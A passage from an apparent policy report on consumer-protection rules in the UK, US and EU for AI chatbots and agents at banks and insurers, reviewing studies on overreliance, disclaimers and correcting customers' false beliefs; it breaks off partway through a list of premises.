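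Banks should also prepare for customers who use their own AI agents to deal with them. They need to establish whether they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should consider whether to accept payments from agents, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

These checks would not always detect overreliance. A customer might agree in January to let an assistant move her spare cash, then find that a transfer in June has left her short for the rent. The bank could confirm in June that the assistant was genuine and had her permission without knowing whether she had understood what she was agreeing to. Mills noted that a single act of consent may not be enough for an agent that keeps acting, and that harm may occur before the customer is aware of it. A bank could reduce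 the risk by asking her to renew her permission regularly, or before any transfer that would take her balance below a level she had chosen.

The FCA has also warned technology companies that they can't avoid authorisation by calling themselves technology providers (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). A company may come under FCA regulation if its AI agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. Some customers of general-purpose assistants could therefore gain more protection as those assistants become able to do these things, even though the assistants' answers remain largely unregulated.

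Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, gave the speech *Financial capability in a digital age* (2026) on 30 November. The same day, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA believes AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Limits are probably better protection than warnings for people who find it hard to judge an agent's decisions, because a £50 cap on each transfer, for example, works even when the customer isn't paying attention.

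### Whether existing rules are enough

The FCA maintains that it doesn't need new rules for AI. According to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, it defended this position before the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises it. The FCA said it would rely on the Consumer Duty, the rules that make senior managers personally accountable, and other existing requirements.

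The Committee thought firms needed more help, and in a report at the start of 2026 it recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The October examples came out before that deadline, but examples alone may not be as comprehensive as the MPs wanted.

Many firms take a position between the two. LawFuel reports that they welcomed the FCA's decision not to write AI-specific rules but struggled to apply the existing ones to new situations. In *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry body TheCityUK also asked for targeted clarification, particularly where unregulated technology providers are involved. Some respondents quoted by Mortgage Solutions went further and wanted defined standards on transparency, suitability and liability for AI-generated advice.

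The FCA's statements differ in legal force. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the good and poor practice material as guidance rather than new rules.

| Statement | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|
| Consumer Duty rules | Yes, they bind firms the FCA regulates |
| The law on authorisation | Yes, it binds any business that carries out regulated activities, including technology companies |
| FG21/1 | Not by itself, but it explains how firms can meet rules that do bind them |
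| Examples of good and poor practice, October 2026 | No, they illustrate how existing rules apply |
| Call for disclaimers, October 2026 | No, it is a request to AI providers |
| Statement on AI agents, November 2026 | It adds no new rules, but many of the duties it describes already bind firms |
| Mills Review and Treasury Committee report | No, they make recommendations to the FCA |

A bank would still be unwise to ignore the examples. Latham & Watkins expects the FCA to look more closely at how firms use AI, and advises firms to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations.

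There is a good argument for general rules. A detailed rule written for the chatbots of 2023 might have required a warning under every answer. That would do little for a customer whose agent now moves money without showing her an answer, and firms could comply while their customers continued to lose money. The Consumer Duty avoids both problems because it concerns what happens to the customer.

Two banks can measure different things and both believe they comply. One might check whether its assistant's answers are accurate, and the other might ask customers whether they were satisfied. Neither would learn how many people acted on a wrong answer, or whether vulnerable customers did so more often. The FCA could close this gap without a new rule by explaining what evidence it expects firms to collect.

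Better records would also help customers who complain. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the ombudsman service wants the FCA to clarify what records firms should keep, how customers can reach a human, and how firms should explain AI's part in a decision. Without the firm's records, customers have to supply their own evidence, as Moffatt did with his screenshot.

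## What US and EU rules require of firms

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general equivalent of the UK's Consumer Duty. US and EU banks must follow narrower rules, most of which lawmakers wrote with human staff and printed documents in mind. These rules deal fairly well with an assistant that gives a false answer, but much less well with one that leaves a customer's own mistake uncorrected.

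### Unfair, deceptive and abusive acts

The Dodd-Frank Act, a US law from 2010, bans banks, lenders and other providers of consumer finance from unfair, deceptive or abusive acts. The ban has no exception for chatbots. Suppose a customer asks her bank's assistant what happens if a payment overdraws her account. The assistant says overdraft cover is free, and the bank then charges her $35.

- A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer who is acting reasonably, about something that affects her decision. The bank need not have intended to mislead her.
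- An act is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to customers or competition don't outweigh. A small loss can count as substantial if many people suffer it.
- An act can be abusive if the firm takes unreasonable advantage of a customer's lack of understanding, or of her reasonable reliance on the firm to act in her interests.

The assistant's answer looks deceptive. It may also have been unfair, but that could depend on whether she should have checked the bank's list of fees. Air Canada made a similar argument about its customer in the Moffatt case and lost.

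Of the three tests, only the abusive test mentions reliance, but an honest mistake doesn't obviously take advantage of anyone. The case would be stronger if the bank had learned that its assistant was giving this answer and chose not to correct it because of the fees. The bank would have collected $70,000 from 2,000 such customers.

The Federal Trade Commission Act similarly bans unfair and deceptive acts by companies that make general-purpose assistants, but it has no separate test for abusive acts.

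### Reporting a stolen payment to a chatbot

US law is more specific about unauthorised payments from a bank account. Under a federal rule called Regulation E, the process works as follows:

1. The customer tells the bank, orally or in writing, within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the payment.
2. The bank investigates, normally within 10 business days. It can usually take up to 45 days if it first credits her account with the disputed amount.
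3. If the bank finds an error, it corrects it within one business day. If not, it sends her a written explanation.

The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment. She only has to identify her account and explain as well as she can what she thinks is wrong, and she doesn't have to use legal terms. "$240 has gone and I've never been to that shop" should be enough.

A chatbot may not recognise such a message as a dispute. The CFPB warned in 2023 that some chatbots and scripted staff respond only to particular words. The official commentary on Regulation E lets a bank require customers to report errors to a particular phone number or address, but only if the bank has reasonable procedures for directing people there when they try to report another way. A chatbot that answers with a list of recent transactions neither accepts the report nor directs the customer elsewhere. The bank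 would struggle to argue that its duty never began because its chatbot failed to recognise her message as a dispute.

A customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft can lose at most $50, but one who reports it later can lose up to $500. If she tells the chatbot on the first day and wrongly believes it has passed the message on, her liability may differ by up to $450 depending on whether that chat counts as notice.

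### What remains of the CFPB's 2023 warning

The CFPB held that chatbots must comply with the same federal laws as the staff they replace, and that firms may be liable when they don't. Its 2023 report identified three main legal risks: a chatbot might give inaccurate information, fail to recognize that a customer was invoking a federal right, or fail to protect customers' data.

The report also quoted Senate testimony from May 2023 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said users needed to take responsibility for verifying models' output. Altman also worried that users would think less critically as models improved. The CFPB mostly put that responsibility on firms, arguing that customers rightfully expect straightforward answers.

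This was only a warning. A footnote states that the report does not impose any obligations or interpret any statute, so it created no duties for the agency's later changes to remove.

Those changes did make the underlying laws less likely to be enforced. In April 2025 an internal memo set out plans to halve the CFPB's examinations of firms and leave more work to the states. In May the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents, including an opinion on a law that requires the largest banks to answer customers' requests for information about their accounts. Congress cut the cap on the agency's funding by nearly half in July. The customer with the $35 charge has much the same federal rights as she had in 2023, but federal officials are less likely to enforce them.

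Other federal regulators have not filled the gap for assistants that take actions. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding such assistants from their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite.

### State regulators and the question of who pays

State attorneys general can enforce the Dodd-Frank ban, but they generally can't use it directly against national banks, which include most of the country's largest. They can also enforce their states' own consumer protection laws. PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, set up a unit in November to enforce rules on AI. The unit mainly enforces a state law on the safety of the most powerful models, which has little to do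 with whether a bank's chatbot explains a fee correctly.

In the week before 7 December 2026, the New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, asked firms for information about AI agents that deal with consumers. According to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026), the questions cover the agents' uses, benefits and risks, their data and training, the actions they take, the controls on them, and cybersecurity. Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting head, said the answers would inform future policy.

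*New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the department also wants to know who pays for an assistant's recommendations. Suppose an assistant compares five credit cards and recommends one whose issuer pays $150 for each new customer. A customer who assumes the ranking is neutral could check the annual fee and interest rate, find both accurate, and still end up with the wrong card. Telling her about the payment might not be enough, since a similar disclosure backfired with the ferry passengers described earlier.

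These questions impose no duties on firms that use AI assistants. The department's earlier guidance on AI covers cybersecurity and how insurers set prices and choose whom to insure, but not whether a chatbot's answers are right. *Key Actions State Financial Regulators Can Take to Promote Responsible Use* (2025), from the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, asks state regulators to ensure that people can get their problems resolved promptly when firms use chatbots, which suggests that states did not already require this.

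### US insurers

State regulators supervise US insurers, and the CFPB has little authority over them. In December 2023 the regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, issued a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI (Krawiec, 2024, *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Proposed Circular Letter*). The bulletin applies only in states that adopt it, and roughly half have.

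The bulletin states that existing insurance law, including the law on handling claims, applies to decisions insurers make with AI. It says each insurer should have a written programme for managing AI that covers testing, oversight and systems bought from other companies. It deals mainly with decisions, such as whether to pay a claim. A chatbot that misstates a deadline hasn't made a formal decision, but a customer may give up her claim because of the error and go unpaid, as she would if the insurer had rejected it.

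State insurance claims laws address the problem more directly. Many follow a model law that forbids insurers from knowingly misrepresenting policy terms to claimants. A chatbot's mistake may not count as "knowing", at least until someone at the insurer finds out about it. California's regulations go further, requiring an insurer to tell a policyholder who makes a claim about all the benefits, time limits and other provisions that may apply, whether or not she asks.

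### The EU right to reach a human

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2011/83/EU* (2023), also known as Directive 2023/2673, covers financial services that firms sell at a distance, for example online or by phone. It gives a customer dealing with an online tool "a right to request and to obtain human intervention" before she signs a contract. The directive's introductory text names chatbots and robo-advice as examples of such tools. It also says the human help should be free and available during the firm's business hours, so the right won't help a customer who is about to sign outside those hours.

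The firm must also explain the contract well enough for the customer to judge whether it suits her needs and finances. Copying out the standard information may not be enough. Suppose she is about to put €8,000 into an account that locks her money away for two years, and she writes, "I can take it out if the car breaks down, can't I?" A chatbot that replied only with the interest rate would not have explained the contract adequately, because the lock-in is one of its main effects on her. In this case, the rule comes close to requiring the firm to correct her mistaken assumption.

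If a customer later complains that nobody explained the lock-in, the firm has to prove that it did, so it has good reason to keep a record of the chat.

Once a customer has signed a contract, her right to a human applies only "in justified cases", which could include renewing the contract, being in major difficulty or needing the terms explained again. The directive also covers only the initial agreement, not later transactions that form part of the same service. It therefore covers opening a current account but not deposits and withdrawals, which are what people ask their bank's chatbot about most days.

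The biggest exception is for products that have their own EU rules on explanations, which apply instead of the directive's. The directive's introductory text gives the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance sales as examples. Most people buying insurance therefore can't rely on this directive to reach a person instead of a chatbot, and the EU's insurance sales law contains no matching right.

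### Changing one's mind after signing

The directive also usually lets a customer withdraw from a contract within 14 days, or 30 days for a personal pension, without giving a reason. She doesn't need to have spotted an error in the chat. A firm that sells online must provide a clearly labelled button for withdrawing. If it gave her the required information less than a day before she signed, it must also send her a reminder of this right between one and seven days after signing.

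A reminder could help an anxious customer who accepted the first answer that promised relief and has calmed down a few days later. It would do less for someone who still believes the answer. The customer with the locked account may not discover her mistake until the car breaks down in month five, long after the 14 days have ended. The right also doesn't cover investments whose price moves with the market, or travel insurance lasting less than a month.

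Firms must not design their websites or apps to deceive or manipulate customers. Each EU country has to act against at least one of three practices: making some choices more prominent than others, repeatedly asking for a decision the customer has already made, and making it harder to cancel than to sign up. An assistant that offered payment protection again each time a customer refused it would be engaging in the second practice.

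### How far member states have applied the rules

EU directives take effect through national laws, and a customer can't normally enforce one directly against a private bank. Member states had to pass laws for the distance-selling directive by 19 December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026. On 30 January 2026 the European Commission sent warning letters to 21 of the 27 member states for not reporting that they had fully passed these laws, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU unveils latest infringement package* (2026).

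Digital Policy Alert's *Order No. 2026-2 relating to the remote marketing of financial services* records that France adopted its measures on 5 January and that they came into force on time. Arthur Cox's *Distance Marketing Reforms* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Ireland had published nothing by 19 June, the day the rules were due to take effect. Ireland also planned to do no more than the minimum on manipulative design. For much of 2026, customers of the same online bank in Lyon and Cork could therefore have had different rights to reach a human.

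The Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, has had similar delays. It covers personal loans, including small loans and buy-now-pay-later credit that earlier rules left out. Its start date is 20 November 2026, according to *Distance Marketing of Financial Services Directive (EU) 2023/2673*, a page from Malta's consumer authority (MCCAA). The Portugal Brief's *Brussels Fires Twelve Legal Warnings at Portugal in a Week* (2026) reports that Portugal and 15 other countries received a second and final warning in October, seven weeks before that date. If a country doesn't respond adequately, the Commission can take it to court.

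### What lenders have to do

The credit directive requires the same kind of explanation as the distance-selling directive, and lenders must give it free of charge before the customer signs. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a customer can afford a loan, the customer can ask for a human to explain the assessment and review the decision.

Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2* describes both the distance-selling directive and the credit directive as guaranteeing access to a human when people deal with systems such as chatbots. The distance-selling directive clearly does, but the credit directive ties this right to the affordability assessment, so it may not help a borrower who has already passed it but doesn't understand the chatbot's explanation of late fees.

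The credit directive also requires lenders to have ways of detecting early that a borrower is in financial difficulty, and to refer people who can't keep up with payments to debt advice. In the Lending Standards Board's exercise, a UK firm's chatbot asked a customer who had just lost their job to try a few key words. The directive doesn't cover that firm, but the chatbot's response would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The directive doesn't require lenders to detect when a customer has misunderstood something, which is a different task from detecting financial difficulty.

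### The AI Act and the insurance authority's opinion

The EU's AI Act applies directly, without needing national laws. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* gives customer-support voice assistants, complaints chatbots and fraud-reporting hotlines as examples.

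The duty doesn't apply if staff use AI to draft replies and exercise real judgement over them. Simply pasting in the AI's suggestions doesn't meet that standard. A customer in Mr C's position would know which kind of "agent" had told him about the money, but not whether the answer was right.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, where this distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the firm didn't intend the distortion. But the system must exploit the vulnerability, and a chatbot that misstates a deadline to everyone who asks doesn't exploit anyone's age or poverty. The ban is more likely to cover an assistant that has learned to promote expensive loans to people whose accounts show they are running out of money.

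The Act's list covers older people and people in poverty, but it doesn't include low financial literacy. An anxiety disorder may count as a disability, but a few hours of panic about a blocked card probably doesn't, even though that is the kind of anxiety studied in the experiments on advice.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which coordinates national insurance supervisors, published an opinion on AI in August 2025. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, which would include most customer-service chatbots. Under the opinion, insurers should manage these systems in proportion to the risk, with attention to fairness, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The opinion is addressed to supervisors and gives customers no new rights, but a supervisor could use it to ask an insurer how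 often its chatbot gets deadlines wrong.

### An anxious customer and a false deadline

Suppose a storm damages a woman's roof in March and the repair will cost 6,000 dollars or euros. In October, already anxious about money, she asks her insurer's AI assistant whether she can still claim. Her policy gives her a year, but she believes the assistant when it tells her the limit was six months, and she gives up on the claim.

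| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules cover the false answer? | Mainly state insurance law and general contract law | National laws on misleading practices and on insurance contracts |
| Must the insurer disclose that she is talking to a machine? | Only in some states | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| Does she have a right to a human? | No general federal right | Not under the distance-selling directive, since insurance has its own rules on explanations |
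| Who must prove what the assistant told her? | Usually she must | Usually she must, though authorities can require the insurer to show that its statements were accurate |
| Who must prove that her claim was late? | Usually the insurer, which in many states must also show that the delay harmed it | This depends on national law |

If she learns the truth by February, she is still within the year, so in both places she can claim under the policy and the insurer has to handle the claim as usual.

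Her position is harder if she finds out in May, after the real deadline has passed. In the United States she could argue that the insurer can't rely on a deadline it caused her to miss, a principle called estoppel. She would generally have to show what the assistant told her, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she lost out as a result. State insurance regulators could also act, but often only if the insurer knew about the misstatement or made such mistakes regularly.

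The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is stricter about a single mistake. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the directive as covering misleading actions and omissions before, during and after a transaction. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had told one customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. UPC argued that this was an isolated clerical error. The court held that the error could still be a misleading practice, even though it was unintentional, affected only one person and concerned something he could have checked.

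That reasoning would apply to the woman with the damaged roof. Under the directive, deciding not to use a contractual right counts as a decision, just as buying something does, so giving up her claim is enough. She wouldn't need to prove that her anxiety made her more likely to believe the assistant, since a false deadline would mislead most people. National law should also give her a way to seek compensation, though she would have to show her loss.

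In both the US and the EU, a customer's main difficulty may be proving that her conversation with an insurer's AI assistant happened. Once she closes the chat window, the insurer may have the only copy. EU data protection law lets her request the personal data the insurer holds about her, which should normally include the chat, and the insurer generally has a month to respond. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

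A customer trying to recover a stolen payment is better protected in both the EU and the US. Under EU payment rules, she has up to 13 months to report the payment, but must do so without undue delay once she notices it. The bank then has to prove that the payment was properly authenticated. The US deadline is much shorter, but the burden of proof is also on the bank.

### When the mistake is the customer's own

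Now suppose the false deadline came from her. She writes, "I've missed the six-month limit, so how do I close my claim?" The assistant correctly explains how to close it, and she still loses the 6,000.

No general rule in the United States or the EU requires a firm to notice and correct a mistaken assumption like this one, though a few rules come close to requiring this in particular situations. California's regulations would help her most, since the insurer has to disclose the time limits that apply to her claim. In the EU, she could argue that the assistant misled her by leaving out something important. The Court of Justice's UPC decision doesn't settle that argument, because UPC had stated the wrong date itself. The EU's rules on explanations would help only if she had made the mistake before buying a product they cover.

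The Dodd-Frank ban on abusive acts would be relevant if a bank, rather than an insurer, had profited from a similar misunderstanding. A regulator would probably need evidence that the bank took advantage of the misunderstanding and didn't merely overlook it.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's current directive on misleading practices with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state. In its explanation for the proposal, the Commission notes that unfair digital practices particularly affect vulnerable consumers. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal.

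Rules that depend on what a firm knew give it a reason not to look for problems. Suppose an insurer searches its chat records and finds 300 customers who mentioned the wrong deadline and weren't corrected. It could contact them all, but if it does nothing, a regulator can show that it knew. An insurer that never searched might be in a safer legal position, even though its customers lost just as much. State insurance commissioners counter this incentive in their bulletin by expecting insurers to test their AI systems. But an insurer could test whether each answer is accurate and still miss all 300 customers, because the answers they received were correct and only the deadlines they mentioned were wrong.

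## Designs that reduce overreliance and correct mistaken assumptions

More accurate answers would not have helped the 300 policyholders who mentioned the wrong deadline. Firms also need to help customers question answers, and to correct customers who start with a false belief. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people notice an assistant's errors and found few studies of organisations' own assistants in real settings. Most of the trials below used general-purpose models or simulated systems, and none set out to recruit financially vulnerable customers.

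Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which many experiments treat as one. A design that only increases doubt may not protect a customer, because she may doubt the assistant's answer about her overdraft, fail to find the fee in a 40-page document, and act on the answer anyway.

### Disclaimers

A disclaimer can work only if it makes people doubt an answer enough to check or reject it. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an argument for the other, supposedly from ChatGPT. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

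These students hardly followed the advice in the first place, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The cases were also ambiguous by design, so a student who switched hadn't necessarily over-relied.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested a disclaimer on people who followed advice far more readily. Its 400 US participants, recruited online, answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw the advice unaltered. Others saw it with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted in red, or with the answer implied rather than stated. The first two columns of figures cover cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last column is calculated from them and counts both following right advice and resisting wrong advice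 as good decisions.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Good decisions per 100 if 90 pieces of advice were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 64 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 53 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 59 |

Of the three measures, only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and none significantly changed how many questions people got right. The disclaimer produced no clear improvement when the same people guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. It is easy to add and did no apparent harm, but one good result on two logic questions is weak evidence for putting it under every answer in a banking app.

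The wording of the warnings may explain part of the difference between the two trials. Both warnings told people to check what they read, but only the one in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also reminded them to adapt the advice to their own problem, because the model might lack information about their circumstances. Blanchard and colleagues found the weakest and most mixed evidence for general warnings, and more promising but limited evidence for telling people where a system tends to fail. A bank could therefore replace "AI can make mistakes" with "This answer assumes you don't use your overdraft".

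Even a specific warning may lose its effect with repetition, as people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. A customer who sees the same sentence under 50 correct balances has little reason to read it under the 51st answer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found high trust in advisory text whatever disclaimer came with it, averaging 3.94 out of 5, although trust ratings don't measure what people would have done with the advice.

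Neither trial reported whether the warning was less helpful to people with low literacy. It may be, because "verify this" helps only customers who know where to look and can understand what they find.

### Stated uncertainty

An assistant that marks its doubtful claims should help customers decide which ones to check. In the trial above, highlighting did make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it seems to have put them off right advice too. The fall from 66% to 52% could be due to chance. If it is real, highlighting would improve decisions only when more than about 44% of the advice was wrong, and a bank whose assistant was that unreliable should switch it off. (The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. A bank might accept many rejected right answers to prevent one ruinous transfer.)

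Part of the problem may be that the highlighting marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and an improbable word is not necessarily a doubtful fact. A model might split its probability between "roughly" and "about" but assign a high probability to an out-of-date tax rate. People who saw the highlighting also gained more confidence when they were wrong about whether to follow the advice than when they were right.

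Blanchard and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment, in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how confident people were and how accurate the model was. For customers who struggle with numbers, a sentence naming the missing fact would probably be more useful than a percentage. If the assistant says "I can't see your other debts, so I can't tell whether you can afford this" instead of "72% confident", the customer knows what to check.

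### Explanations and sources

Explanations are risky partly because people like them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults eight factual questions that most people can't answer, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant, and half of the answers were wrong. When the answer was right and came without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement from 67% to 78%. Explanations also raised agreement with wrong answers, while clickable sources reduced it.

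Blanchard and colleagues suggest this is because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to check, whereas a source does make it easier to check. Explanations did sometimes expose a mistake. Of the 12 written for wrong answers, 3 contradicted themselves, while none of those written for right answers did. People who spot a contradiction rely on the answer less, but a customer has to know what "fixed term" means to notice that a two-year fixed-term account can't also let her withdraw at any time.

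In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched people use ChatGPT and found that checking its sources didn't always protect them from its errors. In four of the 30 recorded checks, the person still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer. A link to the exact sentence in a policy would help a struggling reader more than a link to the whole document, though the trial didn't compare the two.

The largest test in finance used a credit-scoring algorithm, not a chatbot. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an FCA research note, asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five fictional loan decisions and paid them for correct judgements. All of them knew that the algorithm could be wrong. An explanation listing all the data available to the algorithm helped people notice when it had left out something relevant, but made them worse at noticing when it had used incorrect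 data. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident challenging its decisions but were, on average, worse at judging them.

Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may make the error harder to notice, or lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule without asking whether the rule was sensible. In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, a written rationale had no detectable effect. Banks therefore shouldn't assume that longer answers are safer, especially for customers who find reading hard.

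### Answering first, and waiting

The idea of slowing people down comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied these "cognitive forcing functions" to AI advice. They showed 199 US online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

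When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who used the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same questions. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

Across all the questions, however, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). If they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests a fall from about 72% to 67%. There was a similar effect in the jar-guessing task in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, where making people work out the advised number cut the share who moved towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%.

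Buçinca and colleagues also concluded, with only partial support from their data, that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. That would be bad news for customers who don't. When the AI was wrong, success at the whole task (finding the ingredient and choosing the best replacement) rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest, a change that could be due to chance. Success at finding the ingredient rose from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second, nearly the same gain. Enjoying effortful thinking is also different from financial literacy, and 86% of the participants who gave their education had a degree or were studying for one.

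Customers in a chat usually don't have an initial answer of their own, but a lender could ask, "What do you expect this to cost you?" before arranging a loan or a payment break. The reply would show any mistaken assumption before the customer acted on it.

The 30-second wait came before people saw the advice, whereas a pause before an irreversible step would come after it, for example just before a customer locks away her savings for two years. If she wrongly thinks she can withdraw early, she will still think so after the pause unless the bank uses that time to correct her.

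Pauses also have drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cautions that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce trust. A customer at a checkout with a blocked card would find even a 30-second pause unpleasant. It makes sense to keep pauses for steps that customers can't undo.

### Asking the customer to say it back

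Nurses and doctors often ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words, a technique called teach-back. A patient may answer "yes" to "Do you understand?" even if she has misunderstood completely, but asking her to explain when she will take her tablets reveals the mistake. A bank's assistant could do the same by asking a customer, "How much will you owe when your payments restart?"

The closest evidence from finance suggests asking customers to explain their beliefs only after they have the facts. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, identified common misconceptions about investing and had one group write down why they believed them. About 20% of that group came to believe the misconception more firmly, compared with 11% of people who did an unrelated task. A customer who explains why she thinks a payment break is free may become more convinced that it is.

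Saying something back after a correction is a different exercise that the experiment didn't test. In a chat, a customer can copy "£250" from the line above without understanding it, and someone who finds writing difficult may feel that the bank is testing her. A choice of three amounts would be easier to answer, but also easier to guess.

### Handoff

If a conversation reaches a member of staff, that person can catch a wrong answer that the customer believes. Neither the trials above nor the mystery shopping described earlier tested this. In the German savings bank experiment, customers were more willing to accept the same advice when a banker was involved, which is a reason for caution.

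As Mr M's case showed, handing a customer over to a staff member helps only if that person checks the assistant's answer. Staff should read the customer's own words and look up the facts in the firm's records before they see the assistant's answer, or at least before they confirm it.

If the assistant hands over to a human only when the customer asks, people who know they are stuck will get help, but those who believe a wrong answer will have no reason to ask. A bank could instead hand over by subject, for instance whenever a customer says she can't make a payment, so that getting help doesn't depend on her spotting the error. This would send many customers to staff unnecessarily, and a long queue could leave an anxious customer worse off than a good automated reply.

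### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

These measures leave the checking to the customer. An assistant can also correct her directly, and Ross and colleagues provide the best evidence that this works. In their study, US adults aged 25 to 65 in full-time work rated ten misconceptions about investing on a scale from −100 to 100. Each then discussed the one they believed most with GPT-4o, whose instructions included finance professors' reasoning.

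In the first of three studies, belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than belief in a statement with no right answer, and the change was still there ten days later. The second study varied the chatbot's instructions. When the researchers told it to correct the misconception, belief fell 49 points more than among people who did an unrelated task. When they told it only to discuss the misconception, belief didn't detectably change on average, and 27.6% of people became more convinced, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task.

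A friendly conversation about a false belief can therefore make things worse. Ross and colleagues think people may take the lack of a challenge as a sign that the belief is reasonable. GPT-4o was also unreliable when asked about the misconceptions directly, and on average it agreed with several of them. Newer models would probably do better, but the tests of false premises showed that they still miss many.

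People who rated their own financial sophistication as below average changed their beliefs more than others, partly because they found the chatbot more credible. This helps them when the correction is right, but the same trust would presumably make them more likely to accept a wrong correction, which they are also the least able to recognise.

The third study varied how advanced the chatbot's arguments were. Arguments pitched at the person's own level reduced belief by 54 points. Arguments pitched well below that level reduced it by about 29 points less, and people found them less convincing. A bank that oversimplifies its corrections for vulnerable customers may therefore make those corrections less effective. The study excluded 56% of the people who received matched arguments and 20% of those who received simpler ones, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

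All of these outcomes are ratings of belief, and participants did not have to make financial decisions such as selling a fund or turning down a loan. The misconceptions were also about investing in general, not the terms of a product the person already owned.

### A payment break on a £5,000 loan

Suppose a customer owes £5,000 on a loan at 20% a year. Her hours at work have been cut, and she writes to her lender's assistant: "I'd like the free three-month payment break. How do I set it up?" The lender offers such breaks but goes on charging interest, so this one isn't free:

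£5,000 × 20% × 3/12 = £250

If the lender adds the £250 to her loan and she repays it over the following two years, she will pay interest on that too, and the break will cost her a little over £300. Her mistake is easy to make. An FCA experiment on presenting the cost of credit found that people poorly understood how repayment length affects the total they pay.

The assistant could reply: "Open your loan in the app, choose Payment break, select three months and confirm. You won't have to make a payment until October." The reply is accurate, but the customer will probably take it as confirmation that the break is free.

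Or it could reply, "You can take a three-month break, but you'll still be charged interest. On £5,000 at 20%, that adds about £250 to what you owe. If you can manage about £83 a month, that would cover the interest and stop the debt growing. You can set up the break by opening your loan in the app and choosing Payment break. If you're worried about affording the payments afterwards, I can connect you to someone now."

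This reply corrects the belief and then gives the steps, because she may need the break even if it costs her £250. Missing three payments could cost her more.

### The argument for a duty to correct

UK, US and EU rules only sometimes oblige the lender to send the longer reply. Whether it has a moral duty to do so is a separate question, and the argument for one has five premises:

1. The customer's question reveals a false belief.
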